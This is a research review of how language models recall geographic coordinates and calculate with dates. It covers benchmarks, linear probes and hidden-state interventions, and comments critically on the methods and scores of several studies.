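In the task with named cities, a typical question is "What is the cardinal direction from Mikkeli to Sosnovka?", with four options. The two cities are always on the same continent, between 200 and 3,000 km apart. Models averaged 51.8%. Poor recall of where the cities are does not seem to be the main cause, because models averaged only 53.6% when the prompt included the coordinates. GPT-5-mini scored 99.8% on finding the bearing but only 46.6% on choosing between north, south, east and west from coordinates, even though the bearing determines the answer.

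The answer key may be part of the problem. One published question gives a point in Kenya and a point in Portugal, and the listed answer is that Portugal is to the west. By the benchmark's own formula, the bearing is about 321 degrees, which is north-west and closer to north than to west. "West" is right only if we compare raw degrees, since the points are 42.7 degrees apart in longitude and 40.2 in latitude. If many questions are like this one, the scores are a poor measure of whether models know directions.

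A smaller experiment in the same paper provides better evidence, because the developers gave GPT-4.1 the same questions with and without coordinates. The 22 questions came from an earlier study and were written to provoke the mistakes that people make about maps. One asks whether Toronto is north-east or north-west of Portland, Oregon. Without coordinates, models answered as if Toronto were farther north because Canada is north of the United States, but Portland is at 45.5 degrees north and Toronto at 43.7.

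With names alone, GPT-4.1 answered 9 of the 22 questions correctly, and adding coordinates raised this to 14. On the ten questions that exploit assumptions about countries, its score rose from seven to ten. On the three questions it gained, the model had either lacked the latitudes or failed to use the ones it had. It got eight other questions wrong both with and without coordinates. The developers attribute this to deeper limits in spatial reasoning. But guessing would normally get a few of eight right, and the same model scored 97.5% on bearing, so there may be a problem with the questions or with how the developers marked them.

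### From countries down to cities

Naming the city at a given point was the hardest task in the benchmark. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, naming the right city for 23.0% of points, the right province or state for 72.9% and the right country for 96.5%. Qwen3-8B got 1.0%, 26.4% and 59.4%.

Some of this fall occurs because towns can be a few kilometres apart, and a model gets no credit for naming a neighbouring one. Given the coordinates of Emure-Ekiti, a town in Nigeria, GPT-4.1 answered Akure, a larger city nearby. A model whose positions were accurate only to within about 100 km would usually name the right country but rarely the right town, which is roughly what these models do.

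The developers also tested whether the models had memorised pairs of coordinates and places. They shifted the points at random, typically by 10 metres to 1 km, and accuracy barely changed. Country-level accuracy stayed between 79% and 82%. They concluded that the models rely on general geographic knowledge. The result is evidence against a lookup of exact digits, but the test is weak because a shift of 1 km rarely moves a point into another country and often leaves it in the same town.

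Another test gave the models a city's name and latitude and asked for its longitude. The average model came within 0.1 degrees (at most about 11 km) for only 8.3% of cities, and the best model did so for 12.4%.

### Street-level questions and tools

The newest models tested on these questions include GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. *LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has 82 questions about West Lafayette, Indiana. The 70 main questions are split evenly among seven types of task, including giving a place's coordinates, the compass direction from one place to another, and the travel distance between two places. To count as correct, coordinates must be within 50 metres of the true position, travel distances must be within 1%, and a direction must match one of eight compass points exactly.

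Without tools, the models answered few questions correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 12.0%, followed by GPT-6 Sol at 11.5%. GPT-6 Luna, a lighter model that the researchers used as their reference, scored 3.1%. No model scored above 13.3% on coordinates or travel distance.

Direction was the only task on which models consistently got some answers exactly right. GPT-6 Luna scored 20% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Imprecise positions could explain these low scores. Suppose two places are 2 km apart and a model's position for each is off in a random direction. Even if the direction were calculated perfectly from those positions, the answer would be the right compass point only about 75% of the time with a typical error of 500 metres, 51% with 1 km and 31% with 2 km.

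A score of 40% corresponds to errors of about 1.5 km, and 20% to errors of about 4 km. In a preliminary test in four cities, Choudhary and colleagues found errors ranging from hundreds of metres to several kilometres when models gave coordinates or named the place at a point. This makes the explanation plausible, but ten direction questions are too few to confirm it.

The travel-distance questions are a poor test of whether a model can work out distances from positions. Travel distance depends on the road network, so a model with perfect coordinates and the great-circle formula would still usually be off by more than 1%.

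Raising GPT-6 Luna's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy only from 3.1% to 4.3%, while the time per question rose from about 6 seconds to 28. Reasoning can improve a calculation, but it can't supply a location the model never learned, such as that of a particular gym.

Tools made a much larger difference. The researchers connected the models to a database of the town's map, with separate tools for looking up places, finding routes and working out bearings. GPT-6 Luna's accuracy rose to 99.3% overall and to 100% on coordinates, travel distance and direction. The model had to choose the right tools and give them the right places, and the software looked up the map data and did the calculations. The high score shows that the model understood the questions, so its failures without tools came from missing knowledge or mistakes in calculation.

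### Does written reasoning help?

Ferreira Rodrigues, Radouane and colleagues (2026), in *GeoBenchLLM*, combined twelve existing datasets into a benchmark of 421,041 questions. They tested small Qwen3 models with written reasoning ("thinking") switched off and on, and two larger models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, with low thinking budgets. The table compares the largest of these Qwen3 models with GPT-OSS-120B on three of the datasets.

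| Task | Qwen3-8B, no thinking | Qwen3-8B, thinking | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the coordinates of real places | 39% | 43% | 72% |
| Yes/no questions about real places | 64% | 67% | 73% |
| Direction between two objects in a described layout | 23% | 53% | 64% |

In the described layouts, the prompt contains all the information the model needs, but the model has to combine statements about where objects lie relative to one another. With thinking, Qwen3-8B's score on these questions more than doubled, while its score on coordinates rose by only four points. The larger GPT-OSS-120B did far better on coordinates than Qwen3-8B. The researchers conclude that size matters most for knowledge of the world, and thinking for tasks that depend on reasoning.

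The comparison with GPT-OSS-120B doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the two models have different developers and training. The comparison between thinking and no thinking is cleaner because the model is the same, but the benchmark has only 87 coordinate questions, so four points is three or four questions. A predicted coordinate counts as right if it falls within a set radius of the true one. The paper doesn't give the radius, so we can't convert these scores into an error in kilometres. It also has no separate score for the distance between two real places.

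### How accurately can models state coordinates?

The benchmarks mostly score answers as right or wrong, but an older study measured the size of the errors. In *The World As Large Language Models See It*, Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 times each for the coordinates of St Anne's Column, a monument in Innsbruck.

GPT-4o's answers had a typical error of 268 metres. On average they were 214 metres too far north and 39 metres too far east, with scatter around that point. Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers were much more consistent, with a spread of less than 20 metres in each direction, but were centred 316 metres too far north. Averaging its 100 answers would therefore remove almost none of the error. The researchers suggest that more prominent landmarks north of the column pulled the estimates towards them.

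An error of 300 metres hardly affects the distance between two cities, but it is six times the tolerance in the West Lafayette questions. Results for a single well-known monument are also weak evidence of how well a model can locate ordinary places. In a broader test, both models had to name the federal state of each of 840 points, spaced 10 km apart on a grid across Austria. GPT-4o was right for 81% of points and Gemini 2.0 Flash for 86%, but GPT-4o missed more than half of the points in the state of Salzburg.

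Errors were much larger in older models and depended on the wording of the prompt. Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, tested several models on 3,527 cities with more than 100,000 people. When the prompt began "The geo-coordinates of", LLaMA-13B, a predecessor of the Llama-2 models, gave usable coordinates for 89% of the cities and was off by 864 km on average. When the prompt began "The latitude and longitude of", the average error fell to 386 km, but the model did so for only 31% of the cities.

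Bhandari and colleagues suggest that models tend not to give coordinates for cities they have little information about. The average error then covers only the cities a model answers for, so averages from models with different answer rates aren't comparable. The 864 km figure is close to the 860 km average error of jacob_drori's probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the models and the lists of places differ, so the match may be a coincidence.

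### Do the distances match the coordinates?

None of these studies examined hidden states, so their scores can't show whether a model used the coordinates that a probe would find. The best-scoring models are closed, so outside researchers can't fit probes to them. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS are open, so a researcher could question either model about pairs of places and test a probe on the same pairs.

Researchers could test one part of this without looking inside the model, by asking it for the coordinates of two places, calculating the distance between them, and comparing the result with the distance the model gives when asked directly. A brief literature search found no such test on real places. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) examines whether models contradict themselves, but on fictional maps.

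Bhandari and colleagues also ran the closest test on real places, asking LLaMA-13B for the distance between every pair of 93 US cities. Its answers had a correlation of 0.92 with the true distances. The researchers then estimated each city's position from its stated distances to the other cities, whose positions were known. The estimates were off by 347 km on average, compared with 190 km using the true distances and 1,440 km using random ones.

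The stated distances therefore fit together into a recognisable map. They contain much more information than counts of the sentences that mention each pair of cities, since a map built from those counts was off by 1,237 km. But the researchers tested stated coordinates separately, on cities around the world, and never compared them with the stated distances.

That comparison would be most useful for places whose coordinates the model gets wrong. If a model puts Paris one degree too far north, its coordinates imply that Paris is 253 km from London. If it also gives the distance as about 253 km, both answers probably come from the same stored position. If it gives the correct 343 km, it must have got the distance some other way, such as from a sentence in its training text.

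## How well do models calculate with written dates, and does probe accuracy predict it?

A question such as "What date is 10,000 days before 5/4/2025?" gives the date in the prompt, so the model only has to recall the rules of the calendar and apply them. Many models still get such questions wrong. Researchers have looked for the cause in how tokenisers split dates and in how neatly hidden states arrange years along a line, which they measure with linear probes. In English and Chinese, models with better probe scores tend to answer more questions correctly, but the evidence that one causes the other is weak.

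### How tokenisers split dates

*Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) compared how different models tokenize the same date. In American order without separators, 27 October 1606 is written 10271606, which divides naturally into the month 10, the day 27 and the year 1606. OLMo, a family of open models, splits it into 10, 27, 16 and 06. Llama 3 and GPT-4o split it into 102, 716 and 06, so the month shares a token with the first digit of the day. Qwen and Gemma models use one token per digit.

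The researchers measure this damage with a date fragmentation ratio:

$$F = 0.10 \cdot \mathbf{1}_{\text{split}} + 0.10 \cdot \mathbf{1}_{\text{delimiter}} + 0.05\,(N - N_b) + 0.30\,\theta$$

The first term applies if the tokeniser splits the year, month or day, and the second if it loses the separators between them. *N* is the number of tokens and *N*<sub>b</sub> the number of natural pieces. θ measures how far the tokens differ from those pieces, from 0 (identical) to 1 (none in common). Llama 3's three tokens match none of the three natural pieces, so its ratio is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40.

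The published ratios don't always follow the formula. Llama 2 splits the same string into nine tokens, which should give a ratio of 0.70, but the paper lists 0.60. The researchers chose the formula's weights themselves and acknowledge that they did not rigorously evaluate the measure.

The DateAugBench benchmark has 6,500 examples: 3,000 questions that mention a date and ask about a passage of text, 1,500 that ask whether two written dates are the same, and 2,000 date arithmetic problems. The three sets use six, ten and five date formats respectively, 21 in all.

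| Model | Question about a passage | Same date or not? | Date arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.2% | 95.7% | 56.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.1% | 97.2% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47.6% | 94.6% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.2% | 90.2% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 10.2% | 89.0% | 31.3% |

Even the smallest Qwen model usually recognised that two differently written dates were the same, though guessing helps on a yes/no question. The models did much worse at date arithmetic. They could evidently read most of the dates, so misreading is unlikely to explain all their arithmetic mistakes.

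Models tended to be less accurate on dates that their tokenisers fragmented more. The correlation between fragmentation and accuracy was −0.61 across six models and four historical periods, and −0.42 across six models and six date formats. Accuracy varied by period, with GPT-4o-mini scoring 61.7% on dates before 2000, 70.5% on dates from 2010 to 2025 and 58.2% on later ones. But unusual years also appear less often in training text, which could lower accuracy however the tokeniser splits them.

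The results by date format raise a similar doubt. OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B scored above 70% on dates written YYYY/MM/DD, which the paper calls a highly fragmented form, but in the low 50s on dates written YYYYMMDD. The slashes may have helped by marking where the year ends.

### How models reassemble the pieces

Bhatia and colleagues gave four Qwen2.5 models pairs of dates in different formats to find out where in the network a model recovers the date. Half the pairs showed the same date. At each layer, they trained a linear probe on the hidden state of the prompt's last token to predict whether the two dates were the same. They recorded the earliest layer at which the probe was right at least 80% of the time.

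| Model | Dates from 1600 to 2010 | Dates from 2010 to 2025 | Dates from 2025 to 2599 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Layer 12 | Never | Layer 12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 15 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Layer 8 | Layer 21 | Layer 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Layer 4 | Layer 17 | Layer 4 |

Larger models repaired fragmented dates sooner when the dates were in the past or future. The 7B model needed only the first 14% of its layers, while the 0.5B model needed half. The researchers conclude that this pattern holds generally, but it fails for dates from 2010 to 2025, where the three larger models all needed between 57% and 61% of their layers.

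The most familiar dates, those between 2010 and 2025, also took longest, which is odd. The researchers suggest that the tokeniser splits the "20" in these years unevenly, but they also report that Qwen's tokeniser splits dates into single digits. A simpler explanation is that the test was harder. Two random dates between 1600 and 2010 usually fall in different centuries, so a probe can often tell them apart from the first two digits of the year. Two dates between 2010 and 2025 always share those digits and may differ only in the month or day.

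The 0.5B model answered 89% of the benchmark's same-date questions correctly, but the probe for recent dates didn't reach 80% accuracy at any layer. The two tests use different dates, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a linear probe on one token can miss information that a model has.

The researchers also tried to trace the order in which Llama 3 combines the fragments. They replaced tokens in the prompt with unrelated ones and measured how much the probability of each date fragment, and of the answer, fell. When they asked whether 03122025 is a valid date, the fragments "25", "220" and "031" became active in turn, in layers 26 and 27, before the answer "yes". For most of 100 dates, they found no fixed order of year, month and day. However, their method for choosing the most likely path favors left-to-right order, and they did not test whether the paths it finds are correct.

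### Setting probe scores beside accuracy

The same three researchers and Ahmad Muhammad Isa then asked whether the arrangement of dates in hidden states predicts how well a model uses them. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called MultiTempBench and ran it on 20 models. They started with 750 English questions from three existing benchmarks, split equally among three tasks:

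- Date arithmetic, such as finding when builders finished a tower if they started on 27 December 2000 and took 14 years.
- Time-zone conversion, such as finding the time in Athens when it is 2 a.m. on a given date in Singapore.
- Temporal relations, such as deciding whether an event in a sentence happened before, after or during a given date.

They translated the questions into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, and native speakers checked the translations. They wrote each question with four date formats, some of which use the Islamic (Hijri) or Chinese lunar calendar, for a total of 15,000 questions. Each prompt contained a question and an instruction to output the final answer, with no worked examples or request for written reasoning.

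The researchers call their probe score temporal linearity. They took dates from the years 1990 to 2024, written in three formats in each language, and averaged several hidden states for each year into a single list of numbers, $\bar{h}_y$. They then fitted a linear formula to recover the year:

$$\hat{y} = W\bar{h}_y + b, \qquad \text{linearity} = R^2(y, \hat{y})$$

They did the same for months and days. A score near 1 means that successive years lie roughly in order along one direction. Plots of the hidden states of a Qwen 3 model show this order developing through the layers. The paths for English, German and Chinese years were tangled at the input and nearly straight by layer 21, while the path for Hausa stayed bent.

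For each language, the researchers compared overall linearity with average accuracy on the three tasks. The table's last column adds an approximate 95% interval for each correlation, assuming that each one covers the 19 models in their main analysis.

| Language | Text in a large web corpus | Correlation of linearity with accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 300 GB | 0.77 | 0.49 to 0.91 |
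| Chinese | 47 GB | 0.75 | 0.45 to 0.90 |
| German | 66 GB | 0.44 | −0.02 to 0.75 |
| Arabic | 28 GB | 0.34 | −0.14 to 0.69 |
| Hausa | 0.3 GB | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.53 |

The correlation was usually stronger for years than for months or days. In English, differences in linearity account for about 59% of the variation in accuracy between models (0.77 squared), compared with 1% in Hausa. The intervals are wide, and German's overlaps heavily with all the others. The amount of training text does not fully explain the order of the languages, because German has more text than Chinese but a much weaker correlation.

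Fragmentation shows roughly the reverse pattern. A revised fragmentation ratio, with weights fitted to human ratings, had a correlation of −0.97 with date arithmetic accuracy in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic, but only −0.17 in English.

They then fitted a regression to all 285,000 answers from the 19 models:

$$\text{correct} \sim \text{fragmentation} \times \text{linearity} \times \text{resource level}$$

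The regression uses the three factors and all their interactions to predict whether each answer is correct. It treats English, German and Chinese as high-resource languages and Arabic and Hausa as low-resource. Each question and each model has its own baseline, to account for differences in question difficulty and model ability.

In the low-resource languages, the coefficient for a one-standard-deviation increase in fragmentation was −0.126. In the high-resource languages, the coefficient was 0.087 for linearity and only 0.009 for fragmentation. If the regression is linear, the two larger effects are a drop of 12.6 percentage points and a gain of 8.7. If it is logistic, a common choice when each answer is right or wrong, they are at most about 3 and 2 points.

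Bhatia and colleagues conclude that models have trouble reading dates in low-resource languages, while in high-resource languages they are limited by how they arrange time internally. They suggest that realigning a model's representation of time may be easier than collecting more text in a language.

### Does linearity explain the accuracy?

The researchers describe their analysis as correlational. They did not change any model's linearity to see whether its accuracy changed too, so something else could raise both. For example, more or better training data could make a model's hidden states more linear and also improve its calculations, even if the model doesn't use that linear structure to calculate.

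If year linearity correlates with accuracy averaged over all three tasks, it may partly be a sign of a generally better model, because only a third of the questions involve date arithmetic. Converting 2 a.m. in Singapore to Athens time, for example, depends on the hour and the two time zones, and has little to do with how linearly the model represents the years 1990 to 2024. Giving each model its own baseline in the regression doesn't remove this problem, because a model can be better trained in some languages than in others.

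The 285,000 answers also make the regression look more certain than it is. Linearity has one value for each model in each language, so 19 models and five languages give only 95 values, 57 of them for high-resource languages, and thousands of answers share each value. A regression with baselines only for questions and models can treat these answers as more independent than they are, which makes its margins of error too small. The claim that the main cause changes with the language relies on an interaction with a p-value of 0.021, even without correcting for this.

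As with days and months, a linear readout of the year would have to be extremely accurate to be directly useful. For the years 1990 to 2024, a readout with an R² of 0.99, rounded to the nearest year, is right only 38% of the time. Being right 95% of the time would take an R² of about 0.9994. Averaging several hidden states removes some noise, so a score computed that way probably understates the error for a single date in a question.

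A probe with thousands of weights can fit 35 averaged points exactly, whatever the hidden states contain. A penalty on large weights would limit this overfitting and a test on held-out years would reveal it, but the definition of linearity includes neither. The scores varied enough between models to produce correlations, so the fit was probably more constrained than the definition suggests, but the size of an R² from so few points means little without a held-out test.

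Some of the accuracy scores are hard to believe as measures of ability.

| Model | English | Hausa | Average of five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.3% | 51.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.7% | 46.3% | 59.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 54.7% | 9.0% | 41.5% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 49.0% | 2.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 19.0% | 2.3% | 16.8% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 14.7% | 4.0% | 16.6% |

Qwen 3 14B scored about the same as a Qwen 3 model with less than a twentieth of its parameters, and much worse than the 4B version. GPT-4o scored 71.3% in Arabic but only 54.3% in English. Qwen 3 and gpt-oss models can write long reasoning before they answer, and they may have failed to give a usable final answer when the prompt asked for one directly. If so, their scores measure how well they followed the format, and two or three such models can substantially shift a correlation across 19 models.

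OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B have identical scores in all five languages, which is very unlikely for two different models and may be a copying error.

GPT-4o also graded the answers, including its own. On 250 answers checked by people, its grades agreed with the majority human verdict 87% of the time. Random grading errors would tend to weaken correlations, but errors that are more common in some languages or answer styles could create false differences.

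The strong correlation (−0.97) between fragmentation and date arithmetic accuracy in Hausa is also hard to interpret. According to the paper, gpt-oss fragments ordinary Hausa dates much less than Gemma 3 does, with ratios of 0.13 and 0.33. Yet gpt-oss 20B averaged only 2.0% across all three tasks in Hausa, while Gemma 3 4B averaged 46.3%. The correlation covers only date arithmetic, but it is still surprising given these averages. Both models also fragment English dates more than Hausa dates, so fragmentation alone can't explain why they do worse in Hausa.

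### What do the benchmarks measure?

Test of Time, one of the three benchmarks behind MultiTempBench, separates questions about temporal arithmetic from questions about the order and meaning of events. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tested whether this division corresponds to two separate abilities. They also used TRAM, another of the three benchmarks. TRAM doesn't make this division, so they sorted its tasks using Su and colleagues' classification in *Timo* (2024). They fine-tuned four open models with up to 12 billion parameters on either the arithmetic or the event questions from one benchmark, then tested them on both kinds of question from both benchmarks.

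Scores rose by 6.8 to 23.1 percentage points on the set used for training, but changed by between −3.2 and +1.1 points on questions of the same kind from the other benchmark. A general improvement in calculating with dates should have carried over. Training on TRAM's arithmetic questions did raise scores on its event questions by 11.1 points, but the models had mainly learned to give answers in TRAM's multiple-choice format.

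The researchers also had GPT-4o rate how much each question demands of 18 general abilities, including quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. For each ability, they estimated how well a model performs as the demand rises. Even when they chose training questions for their quantitative or logical demands, the models improved most in everyday knowledge, knowledge of the social sciences and verbal comprehension.

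In another test, the researchers trained the models on 428 difficult quantitative and logical questions unrelated to time. The models improved at those kinds of reasoning, but their accuracy on the temporal questions barely changed (−0.06 points on average). They conclude that the benchmarks largely reward remembering how time typically works.

This offers another possible reason for the link between linearity and accuracy. A model that has seen more text about dates may both arrange years more linearly and remember more of the patterns that help answer the questions. But arithmetic could matter little on the benchmarks that Abbood and colleagues used. The higher of a question's quantitative and logical demands averaged only 1.57 on a scale from 0 to 5. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, also gained 3.7 points on Test of Time's arithmetic questions after training on TRAM's, although the researchers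 found no consistent pattern in its results.

### The same sum, written two ways

Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, made the arithmetic harder without changing the dates. One question asks for the date 10 years, 0 months and 21 days after 26 February 1068, and another asks for the date 3,674 days after it. Both answers are 19 March 1078, but the version in days requires a model to work out that the ten years to 26 February 1078 include three leap days and so contain 3,653 days, which leaves 21. The researchers then doubled and tripled the number of days.

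The table shows the accuracy of four Qwen3 models with thinking off and on.

| Model | Interval in years, months and days | Same interval in days | Interval three times as long, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, off / on | 74.0% / 89.0% | 2.7% / 59.7% | 0.6% / 53.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, off / on | 81.8% / 98.5% | 8.4% / 88.1% | 0.9% / 85.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, off / on | 97.0% / 98.2% | 20.9% / 89.6% | 14.0% / 85.1% |
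| Qwen3-235B, off / on | 95.5% / 97.6% | 32.2% / 52.5% | 8.7% / 45.4% |

With thinking off, converting the interval to days cut Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 81.8% to 8.4%, although the starting date and the answer stayed the same. An imprecise reading of the starting date would have caused errors in both versions. The model could read the date and add years to it, but it could not reliably count thousands of days.

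Written reasoning raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the version in days to 88.1%, with answers averaging about 3,400 words. Even with thinking off, it wrote about 320 words on that version and 85 on the version with years, so none of these scores measures a direct answer. The model can handle dates far better than its 19.0% in English on MultiTempBench suggests, though the questions differ.

The largest model gained least from thinking. Zhang and colleagues put the limit on accuracy at about 50% and attribute it to what a model can represent internally. That can't be a general limit, because the much smaller Qwen3-30B scored 85% to 90% on the same questions with thinking on. The larger model may have worked less carefully, since it usually wrote less, or made mistakes with leap years and long subtractions.

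Newer small models can do well on shorter chains of dates. *Time as Structure* (2026) tests linked deadlines in legal documents. It changes a starting date and asks the model to correct the chain of two or three later dates that follows from it. Many of the starting dates are deliberately difficult, such as 31 January and 29 February 2024. A small Gemma 4 model got 97% of the first linked dates right, 96% of the second and 93% of the third. The model has to write out every date in the chain, so it can work from a date it has already written instead of keeping that date only in its hidden states.

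### Clock changes and time zones

Calculating with clock times involves rules that ordinary addition doesn't have. If clocks go forward at 2 a.m., one minute after 1:59 is 3:00. When clocks go back, the same time can occur twice. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tests these cases, along with the international date line and UTC offsets such as Nepal's 5 hours 45 minutes. It limits replies to 128 tokens, which leaves little room for intermediate steps, and counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the expected time after the scoring program standardizes its format.

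On 500 questions in everyday language, GPT-5-nano scored 73.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 57.8%. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters scored between 10.2% and 28.0%. A fifth, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0% because it kept repeating the prompt.

These scores depend heavily on the prompt. Spelling out the required format and the clock rules raised Llama-3.1-8B's score to 28.8% and Phi-4's from 28.0% to 45.0%. Eight worked examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 10.2% to 51.8%. On the larger set of computer-generated questions, however, the format instructions lowered Phi-4's score from 40.8% to 35.8%, even though the share of validly formatted answers rose from 74.6% to 97.8%. Poor formatting therefore hides some ability, but models still often miscalculate when their answers are in a valid format.

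Extra training had the same limits as in the work of Abbood and colleagues. Open models trained on 60,011 computer-generated questions scored 74.6% to 86.6% on new questions of the same type. But the models with valid results on both sets scored only 36.6% to 45.2% on the questions in everyday language.

Time zone questions can require recall as well as calculation, because they may name two cities without giving their offsets from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). In *Around the World in 24 Hours*, Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025) separated the two using 332,928 prompts about 289 places. Each prompt gave the time and date in one place, and the model had to work out the time there some hours later, the current time in a second place, or the time in the second place some hours later.

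The models answered each question three times: with a neutral prompt, with an instruction to think step by step, and with an instruction to answer briefly. The main scores use the answer a model gave at least twice. Llama3-70B, the best of the eight open models, correctly answered almost every question that involved only one place. It scored 56.1% on questions about the current time in a second place and 33.4% when it also had to add hours.

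When asked for the time zones directly, the same model gave the right offset for 90.0% of places. If its errors for the two cities were independent and its arithmetic perfect, it would have got about 81% of the two-city questions right. Some of the shortfall comes from daylight saving time, since a city's usual offset can be wrong on a particular date. In a sample of 200 wrong answers to the hardest questions, the model used the wrong offset for at least one city in 48.2%, mishandled daylight saving in 25.3%, and miscalculated the difference between correct offsets in 22.3%.

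Having models write out their steps did not reliably fix this. Asking for short answers lowered every model's scores on the harder tasks. But asking for step-by-step reasoning made the Llama models worse on the simpler tasks, sometimes because they tried to solve a harder problem than the one in the prompt.

Putting the time zones in the prompt raised Llama3-70B's score on the hardest task from 33.4% to 76.3%. Most of the improvement was for places whose time zone the model could already give when asked.

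## Do models use the decoded values when they compare people or places?

Deciding which of two people was born first takes a single subtraction, about the simplest use a model could make of two decoded years. Testing whether a model does this requires measuring how well a probe recovers the years, how often the model gets the comparison right, and whether changing the decoded value changes the answer. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, measured all three for birth years, death years and latitudes. The models' answers about birth and death years depended on the direction that the probe found. There was little sign of this for latitude, where the answers were only slightly more accurate than guessing.

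### Information can be decodable and useless

Earlier work gives a good reason not to skip the third measurement. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe can find information that a network has no use for. They trained sentence encoders, an older kind of network that turns a sentence into one list of numbers, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then fitted probes to predict the tense of other sentences from the encoders' output. For one encoder, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after the past-tense training and 82.9% after training on the same amount of ordinary data, compared with 50% for guessing.

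Much of this came from the encoders' initial word vectors, which already contained information about tense. When the researchers started the same encoder from random vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, whichever data the encoder had trained on. They also invented a task in which a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance, and networks with larger hidden states kept more of this information.

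Language models train on nearly every kind of text, and in some of it a person's birth year helps to predict the next word. It would be surprising if no part of a model ever used the year, but that doesn't tell us whether the model uses it to compare two people. Ravichander and colleagues argue that probe accuracy cannot settle questions like this, and they suggest interventions as a promising alternative.

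### Stating a value and comparing two

El-Shangiti and colleagues used versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B tuned to follow instructions. They took 5,000 people and places from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked the model for each birth year, death year or latitude. They kept only the names for which the model gave the right value, counting a latitude as right if it matched to the whole degree. From these names they made 5,000 questions about pairs, such as whether Cristiano Ronaldo was born before Lionel Messi.

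They tried ten wordings of each question, all requiring a one-word answer, so the model couldn't write down the two years first. The table shows accuracy on the original questions ("states the value") and on the comparisons.

| Model and quantity | States the value, best wording | Compares, best wording | Compares, average of ten | Compares, worst wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, birth year | 72.3% | 75.6% | 63.4% | 50.0% |
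| Llama 3 8B, death year | 67.0% | 74.8% | 55.7% | 50.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, latitude | 72.0% | 56.0% | 50.8% | 37.8% |
| Mistral 7B, birth year | 75.4% | 67.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, birth year | 40.8% | 58.1% | 26.9% | 3.8% |

Their probe uses partial least squares, which looks for a few directions in the hidden states that vary as closely as possible with the quantity. The probe is linear, and it predicts the year or latitude from a weighted sum of a hidden state's scores along only five directions instead of thousands. The researchers fitted it to the hidden state of each name's last token within the comparison question. Its R² was above 0.8 for all three quantities in Llama 3 8B and for birth year in the other two models.

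Comparing these estimates directly would put about 85% of pairs in the right order, according to the formula for random pairs. Comparing the values the model can state would get nearly all of them right, because the questions include only names for which the model had passed when asked for the value. Llama 3 8B scored lower than both, with 75.6% for births, 74.8% for deaths and 56.0% for latitude. A model would get these scores if it worked out the answers to about half of the questions about people and an eighth of those about places, and guessed the rest.

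A probe can recover the latitudes of places from one model, and the model can output them to the nearest degree for 72% of places, but it can hardly identify which of two places is farther north.

The wording of the question made a large difference. Llama 3 8B was right 74.8% of the time when asked whether X's death was "prior to" Y's, but only 53.5% of the time when asked whether X died "before" Y, assuming that the researchers list the wordings in the same order as the scores. Both questions require the same two years, so imprecise years are unlikely to explain the 21-point gap. The wording may have changed what the model recalled, but it seems more likely to have changed whether the model compared the years at all. On five of the ten wordings about deaths, the score was within half a point of 50%, which is what a model would get by always answering "yes" if half the correct answers are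 "yes".

Some of the scores also depend on the answer format. Qwen2.5 7B scored between 3.8% and 9.2%, far below chance, on the four wordings about births that call for "True or False" or "Correct or Incorrect" instead of "Yes or No". The model probably answered in some other form, so its average of 26.9% is very weak evidence of whether it can compare years. The score on the best wording is a fairer measure of ability for all three models, although picking the best of ten slightly overstates it.

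### Shifting one of the two names

To test for use, El-Shangiti and colleagues changed the hidden state of the second name in the question. They took *v*, the direction of the probe's first component, scaled it to length 1 and added a multiple α of it to the hidden state *h* at the name's last token:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Ronaldo was born in 1985 and Messi in 1987, so the answer to whether Ronaldo was born first is "yes". If the model compares the two along this direction, then shifting its representation of Messi far enough towards earlier years should change the answer to "no". The researchers measured the share of questions on which the shift changed the model's answer. For comparison, they also shifted the representation in a random direction.

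In Llama 3 8B, shifting along the probe's direction changed clearly more answers for birth and death years than shifting along the random direction did. Mistral and Qwen gave similar results for birth years. The shift worked only in the earlier layers of each model. Its effect peaked around layer 11 of 32 in Mistral and around layers 3 and 12 of 28 in Qwen, and it was gone by about layer 16 in both.

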